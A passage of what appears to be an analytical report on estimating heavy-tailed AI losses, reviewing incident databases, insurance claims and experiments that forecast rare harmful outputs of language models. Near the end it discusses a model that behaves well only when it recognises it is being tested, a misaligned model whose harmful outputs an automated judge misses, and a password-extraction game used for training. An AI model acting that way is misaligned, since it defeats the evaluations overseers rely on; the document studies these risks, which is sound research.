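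P(T > t) = (1 − ε) · P(T₀ > t) + ε · P(Z > t).

Experts choose ε and ξ according to how prone they think the AI is to rare failures, and revise them as data come in.

The second method starts with the old distribution unchanged. Perrier's example is a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machines. The analyst refits it as AI data arrive, checks the fit with a statistical test, and switches to a heavier-tailed family if the fit is poor. This is a slow way to discover a heavy tail. All the moments of a Weibull distribution are finite, so the estimated mean stays finite until a test rejects the Weibull. If extreme failures have a probability of 0.001, adding them never changes the probability of exceeding a given value by more than 0.001. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the two that Perrier suggests, would need almost two million observations to detect such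 a small difference. (The other, the Anderson–Darling test, gives more weight to the tails.)

Perrier demonstrates the approach on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking items in the warehouse, and delivering them. Without AI, the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%, picking takes 10 time units on average, and delivery takes about 3. AI cuts the typical forecast error to 10% and the average picking time to 8, and speeds up delivery, but it also adds a small chance of an extreme outcome (2% for forecasting and picking).

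One version of the simulation links the stages with a Gaussian copula. The other uses a Markov chain, in which each stage can be working, in minor failure or in major failure, and the condition of one stage affects the next. In the Markov version, AI makes minor failures rarer but adds a small chance of going straight to major failure. The table summarizes the total cost or delay, including its expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

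| | No AI | AI picking only | AI in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copula version** | | | |
| Mean | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| 95th percentile | 42.8 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Expected shortfall | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| **Markov chain version** | | | |
| Mean | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| 95th percentile | 91.4 | 127.6 | 166.6 |
| Expected shortfall | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average outcome while making the tail heavier. This is true only of the copula version, because the mean rises with AI in the Markov chain version. The 95th percentile falls by more than a quarter in one version and rises by more than four-fifths in the other. Perrier presents the numbers as hypothetical, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real AI systems.

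Some of Perrier's inputs don't have the intended effect. The "extreme" forecasting errors come from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 3.7, but the AI forecaster's ordinary errors have a mean absolute size of 8, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than ordinary ones. The copula version's means also imply that it adds signed forecast errors, in which case a large negative error cancels out delays elsewhere. Extreme picking times follow a Pareto distribution, but the main text doesn't give its index. If that index were 1 or less, the true mean and expected shortfall would both be infinite, and the simulated values would depend on the number of runs.

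### How the shape parameter determines the mean

The first method can be worked through for money losses. Suppose an AI deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an extreme loss, and the extreme losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale β of $100 million. The mean of that distribution is β/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, so the tail adds

εβ/(1 − ξ) = $0.1 million/(1 − ξ)

to the expected yearly loss. The table also shows this amount if no loss can exceed $100 trillion, and the loss that the deployment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding in a year through an extreme failure.

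| ξ | α | Added to the mean | Added to the mean, losses capped at $100 trillion | 1-in-100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | $1 million | $0.8 million | $6.9 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | $10 million | $1.3 million | $9.5 billion |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | $1.4 million | $9.9 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | infinite | $23 million | $67 billion |

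Nobody has measured ε or β for AI catastrophes either, but errors in them change the added amount less. It is proportional to each, so doubling ε or β doubles it. Raising ξ from 0.98 to 0.99 also doubles it, and raising ξ to 1 makes it infinite. That last increase raises the quantile in the last column by only 4%. With the cap, the added amount stays finite but still grows more than a hundredfold from the first row to the last.

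All the values of ξ in the table are within the range researchers have found for other hazards. The tail adds $0.17 million with the estimate for economic losses from climate extremes, $0.53 million with the preferred fit to the French cyber complaints, and $2.6 million with the Hill estimate from the same complaints. The added amount is infinite with the central estimates for malicious cyber events in SAS and for nuclear accidents.

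Correcting a bad choice with AI data would be slow. When α is 1.1, about 465 extreme losses are needed to exclude an infinite mean. At a rate of 1 extreme loss per 1,000 deployments a year, collecting that many would take about 465,000 deployment-years, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

### Choosing a comparison class

Analysts who have to price or regulate AI will use some distribution anyway, and borrowing one from a similar kind of loss makes them state parameters that others can challenge. It also discourages them from assuming a thin tail, which would be hard to defend when cyber, operational, nuclear and storm losses all appear to have heavy ones. For ordinary business losses, the argument from company size gives a reason to expect a similar tail index whether or not AI caused the failure.

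That reason doesn't cover catastrophes. Nobody has shown that AI catastrophes share a tail index with any other hazard. A database of data breaches may be a good guide to what a faulty AI agent could cost its owner, but not to the losses if AI helped someone disable a national power grid. Those losses would depend on how long the power stayed off and who relied on it. Different AI catastrophes also need different comparisons, such as past pandemics for an engineered pathogen.

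The available estimates are not a representative sample of hazards either. Chen and Wang gathered their examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, so an analyst can't use their list to estimate how common infinite means are among hazards, or how likely it is that AI losses have one.

Averaging over several comparison classes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst gives 90% weight to the tail for climate losses, with ξ = 0.40, and 10% to a nuclear tail with α = 0.65. With the same ε and β as before, the 1-in-100,000 loss rises from $1.3 billion under the climate tail alone to $2.9 billion under the average. The mean becomes infinite, and would be infinite even if the nuclear tail's weight were one in a million.

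## Records of AI incidents

Perrier recommends using borrowed distributions only until enough AI data exist. Public databases list about 9,000 AI incidents, roughly the number of losses needed to rule out an infinite mean when the tail index α is 1.1. But they don't give the cost of each incident, so nobody can fit a loss distribution to them.

### How incidents enter the databases

Nearly all the entries in AI incident databases come from news reports. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which groups those about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which clusters news articles and also lists hazards, meaning dangers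 that have not yet caused harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, classifies them by type of risk and rates their severity.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates and hazards. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, the companies involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents.

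Few laws require AI companies to report incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reviews the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no duty to publish them. California's law applies to a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow, and neither state requires publication. These state laws would cover a catastrophe, but they leave out the smaller losses an analyst would need to extrapolate to catastrophic ones.

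The public record depends on what journalists cover. Mengesha and colleagues warn that it is biased toward sudden, dramatic events reported in English and misses slow or diffuse harms. If larger losses get more coverage, the record will make the tail look heavier than it is, as can happen with published cyber losses.

An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) doesn't always stand for one event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries stood for between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because three of them were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Three other entries described safety tests. Counting entries instead of conversations gives a much lower frequency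 and some much larger severities. The total harm is the same, but the mean, variance and other moments of severity are very different.

### Severity ratings

The MIT tracker comes closest to measuring severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. Each incident has three ratings from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. The three ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5.

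The ratings are ordinal: a 4 is worse than a 3, but the scale doesn't measure how much worse, so the ratings alone can't give a mean loss in dollars. If a rating of 1 means a loss of $10,000 and each further step multiplies the loss by 10, a rating of 5 means $100 million, and the ten incidents with that rating add about $670,000 to the mean loss per incident. If each step multiplies the loss by 30 instead, a rating of 5 means $8.1 billion, and the same ten incidents add $54 million.

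The tail index, α, also depends on the dollar losses assigned to each rating. Suppose four times as many incidents have a rating of at least 4 as have a rating of 5. If the smallest loss that earns a 5 is three times the smallest loss that earns a 4, α is ln 4/ln 3, or 1.26. If it is five times as large, α is ln 4/ln 5, or 0.86, and the mean is infinite. The top rating also has no upper limit, so a $10 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss could both be rated 5.

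Giudici and colleagues don't put dollar values on the ratings. They measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive ratings, and find the strongest concentration for environmental and infrastructure harm. They suggest that concentrated categories may deserve a closer look, but caution that concentration is different from severity. In these two categories, the concentration mostly reflects a lack of severe cases. Their index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm scores 0.461. The two categories also have the lowest scores of the ten on a second measure, which rises with severity, so nearly every incident must have the lowest positive rating for both. Critical infrastructure failure is one of the main AI catastrophes that analysts worry about, and the tracker has almost no severe examples of it.

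### Incident counts and crash reports

Even if the databases can't measure severity, they might show how often incidents happen. Abraham and colleagues checked this for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. They compared these reports with the AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

From 2019 onward, the AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so the AIID counts account for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Allowing for delays in reporting raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which was not statistically significant. (The two series don't cover quite the same cars, since the AIID includes some incidents outside California and some Teslas with a human supervising.)

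Abraham and colleagues explain that a count mixes three things. In symbols,

recorded incidents = use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported.

California also requires companies to report the miles driven, which gives a measure of use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents hardly changed. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). For most other uses of AI, nobody publishes a figure comparable to miles driven.

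### A power law in news coverage

One AI incident dataset has a published power law, but it describes news coverage rather than losses. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, and the average was 4.87 reports. They fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident.

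The paper doesn't specify whether the exponent of 2.53 belongs to the density or to the survival function. The fit appears on a plot of the survival function, which suggests a tail index of 2.53 and a finite variance. But researchers who fit power laws often quote the exponent of the density even when they plot the survival function, as Clauset does for wars. If this exponent is the density's, the tail index is 1.53 and the variance is infinite.

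The published totals don't show which reading is correct. About 1,900 incidents had more than 20 reports. If the power law holds above that point, around 12 of them should have more than 151 reports under the first reading, and around 90 under the second. None do, as the largest has 151. That favors the first reading, but the matching method may have cut off the tail. For each report, Zhang and colleagues ran two searches for others about the same event, and each search returned at most 150 candidates.

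The grouping rule matters even more than the cap. A looser rule, tried first, grouped reports A and C together if both matched B, and it put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

With either exponent, the power law describes the number of reports about an incident, which reflects attention rather than loss. As with breached records, the tail index for dollar losses depends on how the count grows with the loss. If the number of reports grows as the loss to the power c, a tail index of 1.53 for reports becomes 1.53c for losses. The mean loss is then finite if c is 1 and infinite if c is ½. Nobody has measured c, and it may not be stable, since a fake video of a celebrity can attract far more coverage than an expensive failure inside a bank.

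### Insurance claims

Insurance claims put a monetary value on losses. In November 2026, Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, published a report on AI losses. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026) carries the press release. The insurer is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros each, including accidents that claimants blame on AI safety systems in cars and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz estimates these cases could cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total. On current claims data, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

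Allianz thinks the true figure is much higher, because insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability, crime or directors' liability claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that most insurers have no system for tracking AI-driven claims, and that employees often use AI tools without approval, which makes AI's role hard to trace. The companies that use AI are also mostly missing from public records, and they barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits described in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026).

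Insurers still have records of AI-related claims that were filed under other categories. Relabeling them would give analysts actual dollar losses, but it would require a definition of an AI loss. Allianz proposes four categories: losses that AI causes directly, losses in which it is one material factor, attacks that it speeds up, and losses that grow because a business depends on it. If attacks sped up by AI count, a stolen database could be an AI loss rather than an ordinary cyber loss, and large cyberattacks could dominate the tail.

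Even well-labeled claims would provide little information about the far tail, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If every policy had a limit of $2 million, losses of $3 million and $3 billion would both appear in the claims record as payments of $2 million.

### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use, as road-safety analysts track deaths per mile. Their incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models. Both indices are set to 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so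 incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

The data have many biases. News coverage of AI incidents rises with public interest in AI, but journalists may also stop reporting failures that have become routine. Companies that spend more on detecting misuse find more of it, and their figures include harms they prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers as well as on the amount of harm. The usage figures mainly reflect consumers, and companies tend not to disclose failures in their own operations. The comparison uses only three yearly data points.

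Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both AIID incidents and lawsuits, so it relied only on the companies' disclosures, which are mostly missing for 2023. The ratio fell much less in a comparison within a single company, OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by an eighth.

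If incidents per unit of use fell by 80%, the total number of incidents would still almost quadruple. Expected losses would then rise unless the mean loss per incident fell by almost three-quarters. Trout and colleagues state that the index does not measure the distribution of losses.

They do see signs that the largest losses are growing. Their examples run from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false AI-generated claims about a Minnesota solar company, which allegedly lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts as a result. But the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses even if the distribution stays the same. With α = 1.1, 3.8 times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about 3.3 times as large. The increase in their examples is far larger, but they chose the examples by hand, so the examples can't be used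 to estimate a change in the tail.

### Old losses come from different systems

Compulsory reporting with dollar figures would fix many of these problems, but much of the record would describe AI systems that are no longer in use. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on its mostly software-based tasks. Trout and colleagues, using an earlier estimate of four months, conclude that actuarial models will always lag behind the technology.

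Task length is a measure of capability, and nobody knows how losses depend on it, so the average of past losses could be far below the average of future ones. The MIT tracker recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to the press release from LiveNews.co.nz. Suppose, for illustration, that the mean loss per incident was $1 million in 2023 and tripled every year. The average over all 939 incidents would be about $5.5 million, but the mean in 2026 would be $27 million. An insurer that set its 2026 premiums from the full record would charge about a fifth of what it needed.

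The insurer could use only the 453 incidents from 2025, but that is too few to study the tail. If the tail is the largest 5% of losses, it would contain about 23 of them. With an estimated α of 1.1, the 95% interval for α would run from about 0.65 to 1.55, so the insurer could not tell whether the mean is finite. Collecting 9,000 incidents at 453 a year would take about 20 years.

The insurer could also keep all the data and model the trend. That works if losses grow smoothly, but it would miss a sudden change. For example, if models became able to help with a kind of attack that was previously too difficult, the insurer would have no earlier losses from which to estimate the cost of such an attack.

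### The Lucretius problem

Future losses can exceed the worst loss so far, so that loss is an unsafe basis for planning when the mean is unknown. Taleb points out in *Antifragile* (2012) that the worst past event had no precedent when it happened either. He calls the mistake of planning for the worst past event the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world to be the tallest he has seen. Taleb's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which engineers built to withstand the worst earthquake on record.

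If losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the chance of a new record does not depend on the shape of the tail. The largest of 2n losses is equally likely to be among the first n or the last n. At the 2025 rate, the number of incidents that the MIT tracker has logged since 2023 would double in about two years. The new incidents would then have a 50% chance of including the worst loss so far, even if AI systems and their uses stayed the same.

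The size of a new record depends on the tail. For a Pareto distribution with tail index α, a loss that exceeds the old record M has probability 10^(−α) of exceeding 10M, which is 1 in 1,000 if α is 3, about 1 in 13 if α is 1.1, and about 1 in 6 if α is 0.8. The median new record is 2^(1/α) times the old one, or 1.9 times for α = 1.1. The mean new record is 11 times the old one for α = 1.1, and infinite for α = 0.8. If α were 1.1, a safety margin of 100% above the worst past loss would therefore cover just over half of new records, but only a small part of their expected loss.

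### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some events could never appear in any record, because nobody would survive to write it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of such events. Suppose a catastrophe happens in some period with probability P, and kills everyone with probability Q if it happens. Anyone looking back on the period must have survived it. Given survival, the probability that the period contained a catastrophe is

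P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ).

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring and a 90% chance of killing everyone when it does, survivors have a 1.1% chance of finding one in their past, so their records would suggest about a ninth of the true risk. If it always kills everyone, survivors never find a past catastrophe, however likely it was. The effect is negligible for catastrophes that rarely kill everyone. If the chance of killing everyone is 1%, survivors have a 9.9% chance of finding one, close to the true 10%.

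The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record has no such bias. One way to see why is to treat survival as evidence too. Suppose a catastrophe would certainly kill everyone, and its probability per period is either 10% or 50%. The chance that people survive one period with no catastrophe in their records is 90% in the first case and 50% in the second. Their clean record therefore favors the lower risk by 1.8 to 1, as it would for a catastrophe that killed no one. The bias appears only if an analyst takes survival for granted before comparing the two risks. A clean record is then certain under either risk, so it can't distinguish between them.

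If Thomas is right, the rule of three applies to extinction too. The disagreement makes little practical difference for AI, because a few years without an extinction are weak evidence on his view and none on the opposing view. Extinctions are missing from the records but could still greatly affect the mean. If one AI catastrophe in 1,000 killed all eight billion people, those events alone would add eight million deaths to the mean toll per catastrophe.

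### Trends in frequent harms

The databases are more useful for tracking harms that are common and usually small. Mengesha and colleagues propose comparing the same narrowly defined harm in two periods. If journalists report the same share of cases in both, that share cancels out, and the ratio of the counts shows how total harm has changed. Dividing this ratio by the change in use gives the change in harm per unit of use. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for harm or use spans more than a factor of 100. Estimates of the mean loss from AI catastrophes can easily span a wider range.

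A few hundred incidents are enough to measure a trend in counts. The MIT tracker's total rose by 48% from 2024 to 2025. If incidents arrive independently, the 95% interval for the underlying increase is about 28% to 71%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The interval covers only random variation, and part of the rise may come from wider use of AI or greater interest from journalists.

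Abraham and colleagues tried to separate these causes for deepfakes, using 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They adjusted the counts for public attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake software, measured by the popularity of eight software projects. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already risen in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This result held when they varied the model's main settings. They describe the rise as a pattern in reporting, because software popularity is only a rough guide to how many deepfakes people make.

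## Experiments that estimate rare failures of AI models

Incident databases contain only failures that somebody reported. Researchers who test a model can query it as often as their budget allows and measure how close it comes to failing. But a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while the most popular models answer billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen daily after release.

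### Forecasting the worst query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to forecast failures by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model's output shows some unwanted behavior. A query with a p of 1 in 1,000 and one with a p of 1 in a billion would both usually pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to fail.

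The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The fraction of all queries that score at least as high as the ith of these is roughly i/m.
3. Fit a straight line, ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten points. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which corresponds to a p of e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

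(The published formula for Q(n) has the wrong sign on b.)

The line implies that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries would have a p of about 10^(−1.78), or 1 in 60.

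A straight line means the scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ = 0. The method is therefore a form of peaks over threshold with ξ fixed in advance. The maximum of a large sample from such a tail approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, so Jones and colleagues call the method the Gumbel-tail method.

Because the slope is fitted to only ten points, its standard error is about 45%. This figure comes from the formula for the regression of rank on size, a similar method that Eling and colleagues used for cyber losses. In the example, a slope one standard error steeper would put the worst of 100,000 queries at 1 in 190, and a slope one standard error flatter would put it at 1 in 8.

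### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

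| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries with p above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

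Errors were much smaller in two other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled full answers from a single model and counted how many contained the key word. The average error was 0.17. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power, and the error was 0.06. The highest probabilities in both experiments were already large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

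The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The ten highest of 1,000 scores span only a tenfold range of rarity, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring p by repeated sampling is expensive. If p is 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs 10,000 samples to see one harmful output on average, and about 500,000 to estimate p with a standard error of 14%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw outputs from a modified version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and correct for the difference. With k outputs x₁ to x_k, the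 estimate of p is

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · T(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, T(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, and U(x) is the probability that the modified version does.

Suppose the modified version gives a harmful output one time in ten, and each harmful output is 1,000 times more likely under it than under the original. About 50 of 500 samples will be harmful. Counting each one as 1/1,000 gives the correct p of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13%. In practice, the ratio T/U varies between outputs, so the method reduces the number of samples needed by less. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling requires.

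The varying ratio can cause the same problem as a heavy-tailed loss. If the modified version almost never produces some harmful output that the original produces more readily, that output has a very large weight, but most samples don't include it. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by using the blend of the two versions that gives the least variable estimates. They checked the results against 10,000 plain samples per query, which is too few to verify a p far below 1 in 10,000, so this check doesn't cover their lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion.

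Repeated sampling alone made the models look less safe. A model with eight billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking a rare event into stages that are each common enough to sample. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion might consist of nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. The paper tests this method on very small models with one to four layers. The method did better in most cases when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a rival method that tended to overestimate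 could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An insurer worried about charging too little might prefer the rival method.

### Predicting risk on new queries

Angell and colleagues also tested whether estimates from one set of queries predict the risk on another. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, giving 7,725 queries, and split them at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If F(τ) is the fraction of queries whose p is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

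1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They took F from the evaluation queries, and the formula predicted the deployment risk well at various thresholds.

This is an easier test than forecasting a real deployment. The second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. It also contained no new requests, because with 25 rewordings of each, the evaluation set almost certainly included some version of every one. And although Angell and colleagues discuss extreme value theory, this test used only the observed frequencies. For any τ above the highest p in the evaluation set, the formula gives a risk of zero, however many queries follow. By the rule of three, about 2,300 evaluation queries without a p above τ still allow 0.13% of queries to exceed it, which would be 1,300 queries in a million. (Rewordings of one request aren't independent, so the true limit is looser.)

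### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, change the model instead of the forecasting method. They first split the error of a Gumbel-tail forecast into three main parts. The first is noise from the particular queries in the test, and this noise has the same distribution for every model apart from its scale. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the straight line implies. The third arises when deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, which also makes the forecast too low.

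Training can reduce the last two. At each step, the researchers split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce

Σ wⱼ · (forecast of the jth highest score − actual jth highest score)²,

where the sum covers scores rarer than any in the test set and the weights wⱼ reflect which deployment sizes matter. They tried this on two tasks. In a password game, a language model had to keep a secret against prompts that tried to extract it. In a gridworld, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps.

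| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test set | 44 prompts | 96 layouts |
| Size of the deployment set | 891 prompts | 1,920 layouts |
| Share of the rare, dangerous kind | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| Reduction in squared forecast error | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Reduction from ordinary training to lower risk or raise reward | less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

In both tasks, a test set had about an 87% chance of containing none of the rare kind. The reductions are in squared error, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8 in the password game and about 4 in the gridworld.

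Training a model to fail more predictably can make failures more likely, because a model that revealed the password every time would be perfectly predictable. In one run without safeguards, training cut the forecast's squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of revealing the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk score. With that rule, the highest probability in the password game fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. A second version keeps the model close to its original behavior and stops training from improving the forecast just by squeezing the scores together. It reduced the squared error by a more modest factor of 4.4.

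Training can also make the score less reliable, because a model might learn to reveal the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. The researchers checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model never revealed it.

### Differences between testing and deployment

Forecasts from a test are reliable only if deployment queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution and leave other cases to later work. Even when the distributions match, a test can miss whole categories of query. A category that makes up 1 in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but would appear about 10,000 times in a billion deployment queries.

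Schwarzer and Niekum found that this matters for real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also proved that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. The Bahadur–Savage theorem relies on the same effect.

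People trying to misuse a model also learn from their failed attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast the results of many attempts from a few, but they assume that every attempt at a task has the same probability of success. That excludes attackers who adjust each attempt based on the last. The number of failures also depends on how often people repeat a query. A prompt with a 1 in 60 chance of making the model fail would cause about 17 failures in 1,000 uses, so failures could come in bursts once people started sharing it.

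A model might also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. If it avoided an unwanted behavior in every test it recognized, and recognized 90% of them, the measured p would be a tenth of the true one. If it recognized all of them, the measured p would be zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate. More test queries of the same kind would not reveal the difference. None of the three main studies measured this effect. Angell and colleagues warn, however, that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that the automated judge fails to detect.

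### The assumed tail

The straight line is also an assumption. Jones and colleagues support it partly by analogy with scaling laws, the regular pattern by which a language model's errors shrink as developers train it with more computing power. The line often fits over the range they tested, but a tail can bend away from it beyond that range.

Estimating the tail's shape from data, instead of assuming it, takes many queries. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted generalized Pareto distributions to toxicity ratings, from 0 to 1, of text from four models. In a first analysis, the shape parameter ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2. A ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for ratings that can't exceed 1. When Zhou converted the ratings to log-odds, which have no upper limit, ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0.

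Small samples were misleading too. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ between two models requires about

15.7 · (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

tail observations from each. For ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.1, that is 1,570 observations, or about 31,400 prompts if the tail is the top 5%. For ξ near 1, it is four times as many.

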